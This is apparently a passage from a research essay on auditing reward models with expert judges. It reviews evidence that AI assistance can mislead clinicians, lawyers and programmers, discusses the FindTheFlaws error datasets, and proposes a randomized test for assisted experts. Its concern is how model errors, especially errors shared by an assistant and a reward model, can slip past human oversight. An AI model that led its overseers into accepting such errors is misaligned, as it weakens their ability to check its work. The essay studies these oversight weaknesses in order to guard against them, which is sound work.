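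Other studies found that explanations did not protect clinicians from biased AI answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased AI answer often kept their original answer or gave a worse one, and showing them the AI's reasoning didn't help. The study's estimates are very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 6 to nearly 5,900. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when they came with visual explanations.

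#### Evidence that experts catch most AI errors

The best results for assisted experts come from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial that compared readings with and without AI help. In 5,264 assisted readings, AI help corrected 477 diagnoses and made 32 less accurate. The AI was wrong in 120 readings (2.3%), and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. With so few AI errors, there were few cases in which experts could be misled. An auditor needs to know how assistance affects experts on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong, where an assistant may be wrong much more often.

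In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of answers from AMIE, a medical AI system. Cardiologists working with AMIE usually noticed them and made fewer errors overall than cardiologists working alone. But the 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists reported, not any they missed.

HealthBench also tested whether physicians could improve on answers written by OpenAI's models. They improved on answers from the September 2024 models but not on those from the April 2025 models. The physicians may have had little left to add, or the rubrics may have rewarded a thoroughness the newer answers already had. Either way, if an expert starts from a strong model's answer and changes little, the auditor gets a reference close to that model's answer. The April 2025 models are well over a year old, and physicians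 may find it even harder to improve on newer ones.

### How checking an answer can strengthen a false belief

The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues (AAAI 2026) tracked people's beliefs as they tried to check a model's answers. Over several weeks, 106 UK freelancers without specialist knowledge each received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they first estimated how likely each choice was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and estimated again. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave a final estimate.

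GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74% correctly after 20 minutes of research per question, so they were no more accurate than if they had copied its answers. Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4, and they answered 73% correctly. Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

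On average, reading GPT-4's answer and researching it each made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. This may be because many of them, according to their written comments, looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and took this as confirmation.

An unsuccessful search for a contradiction is some evidence that the answer is right, but how much depends on the searcher. Suppose a person starts out 75% sure of the answer, and a correct answer never appears to be contradicted. If she would find the contradiction to a wrong answer only 20% of the time, finding nothing should raise her confidence to

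0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80) = 79%

If an expert would find it 90% of the time, the 0.80 becomes 0.10, and her confidence should rise to 97%. A small increase in confidence is therefore reasonable even when the answer turns out to be wrong, but it is a mistake to treat a layperson's search as if it were an expert's.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports existing beliefs. This is plausible, but nobody in the experiment did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't show what unbiased research would have achieved. Participants did move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers also warn that experts may be less biased because they find the answers easier to evaluate. However, an expert loses this advantage if she accepts a plausible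 citation instead of searching.

### Answers with errors that experts have marked

To find out whether experts miss an assistant's errors, an auditor needs answers with known errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of such answers. Four cover medicine, science, mathematics and Python programming. The fifth, CELS, covers law, surgery and Lojban, and experts checked its answers sentence by sentence. Models made some of the errors on their own, while others are deliberate, such as those that experts wrote into solutions to graduate-level science questions.

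The datasets record whether something is wrong and what the error is. This matters because an expert can reject a bad legal answer for a reason unrelated to its real fault. The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the best on each task with human experts. In the table, F1 measures how well they distinguished correct from flawed work, and the last two columns show how often they identified the actual error.

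| Task | Expert F1 | Best model F1 | Expert names error, % | Best model names error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.55 | 0.94 | 34 | 80 |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 85 | 82 |
| Law, by sentence | 0.91 | 0.90 | 59 | 82 |
| Python programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.89 | 0.97 | 60 | 77 |
| Python arguments with a right verdict but wrong reasons | – | – | 26 | 40 |

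The medical exam figures come from a single clinician, while three clinicians voted on the surgery answers, so the first row probably understates how well a panel of experts would do. Picking the best of eight models for each task also favors the models. Claude decided whether each description of an error matched the expert's, and it may have favored descriptions written in a model's style.

The figures in the last row suggest that if an AI critic correctly calls a program faulty but gives the wrong reason, a programmer will usually miss the flaw in its argument. The audit would still record the right verdict, but the developer would try to fix the wrong fault.

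This comparison covers only experts without AI help and AI alone. The nearest evidence on assisted programmers is OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, where critiques barely helped contractors choose the working program, and the contractors missed some false criticisms. No comparable trial seems to exist for lawyers. In LegalRewardBench, law students read Gemini's reasoning before checking some of its labels, but no group checked the same labels without reading the reasoning.

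### A test for assisted experts

An auditor can test assistance on a panel before using it in the audit itself:

1. Collect pairs in which one answer contains a known error. Experts outside the panel can plant errors in sound answers, and datasets like FindTheFlaws can supply natural ones. Include errors that the assistant misses and sound answers that it wrongly criticizes.
2. Choose an assistant from a different model family than the reward model and the policy.
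3. Decide at random which pairs each expert judges with help. Give the experts the same time and reference works for every pair.
4. Record the expert's first judgment of every pair. Then show the assistant's output or, for pairs without help, ask the expert to look again.
5. Settle disputes by evidence, such as a drug reference, a statute or a program run. The people who do this shouldn't know which judgments had AI help.

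Step 4 includes a second look because people sometimes correct themselves when they reconsider. Chanda and colleagues had no such comparison and acknowledge that reconsidering may explain part of the improvement they observed.

The assistant must not see the expert's first judgment, because if it repeats her mistake, she will become more confident in it. Everett and colleagues told their version of GPT-4 to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. Asking for a first judgment may also make the expert's final answer less accurate, since physicians who consulted the AI from the start scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But without one, the auditor can't see which correct judgments the assistant overturned.

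Using another model family reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But if all three models lacked the same fact, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

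Evidence has to settle the disputes because a vote can't correct a false criticism that every expert believes. A doctor who says that an answer omits a drug interaction should be able to cite a source for the interaction.

#### How many judgments the test needs

The test needs many judgments of pairs on which the assistant is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 52% to 34%, like the one with CORA, an auditor would need about 115 such judgments made with the assistant's help and 115 made without it, assuming the judgments are independent. If the assistant is wrong on 12.5% of pairs, a random sample would need about 1,840 judgments in total.

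Selecting pairs that the assistant gets wrong requires fewer judgments, but experts who keep noticing its errors may become more suspicious than they would be in a real audit. Trials that planted errors in half of their cases may have underestimated automation bias for this reason. Making the assistant wrong on a quarter of the pairs would reduce the total to about 920 judgments and arouse less suspicion.

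#### Results that would support each side

The case for using assisted experts as the reference, rather than unaided ones, would be stronger if they found more of the known errors overall, found about as many of the errors that the assistant missed, and raised no more false objections to sound answers. The auditor should decide beforehand how much worse assisted experts can acceptably do on the errors that the assistant missed.

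If AI assistance made experts miss errors they would have found alone, the case for an independent panel would be stronger. How much this matters depends on how many of the reward model's errors the assistant shares. Physicians using CORA gained 16.2 points of accuracy when it was right and lost 18.5 when it was wrong. If the same held for finding a reward model's errors, experts would find more errors with assistance only if the assistant shared fewer than about 47% of them, since 16.2 / (16.2 + 18.5) is 0.47. An assistant that is wrong on 12.5% of all pairs could still share more than half of the reward model's errors if both learned from similar labels.

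Even below 47%, most of the errors that assisted experts missed would be shared ones. An auditor who found both a gain and a loss could use the experts' first judgments as the reference standard and use the assistant only to select pairs for a second check against evidence. That check could also include some randomly chosen pairs to catch shared errors.

On some pairs, the experts will still disagree after the evidence has established every relevant fact. If assistance makes them agree more on these pairs, the auditor shouldn't count that as an improvement, since the assistant may only have persuaded them to adopt its priorities. The auditor should report the experts' first judgments separately, as recommended by those who hold that there is no single standard.
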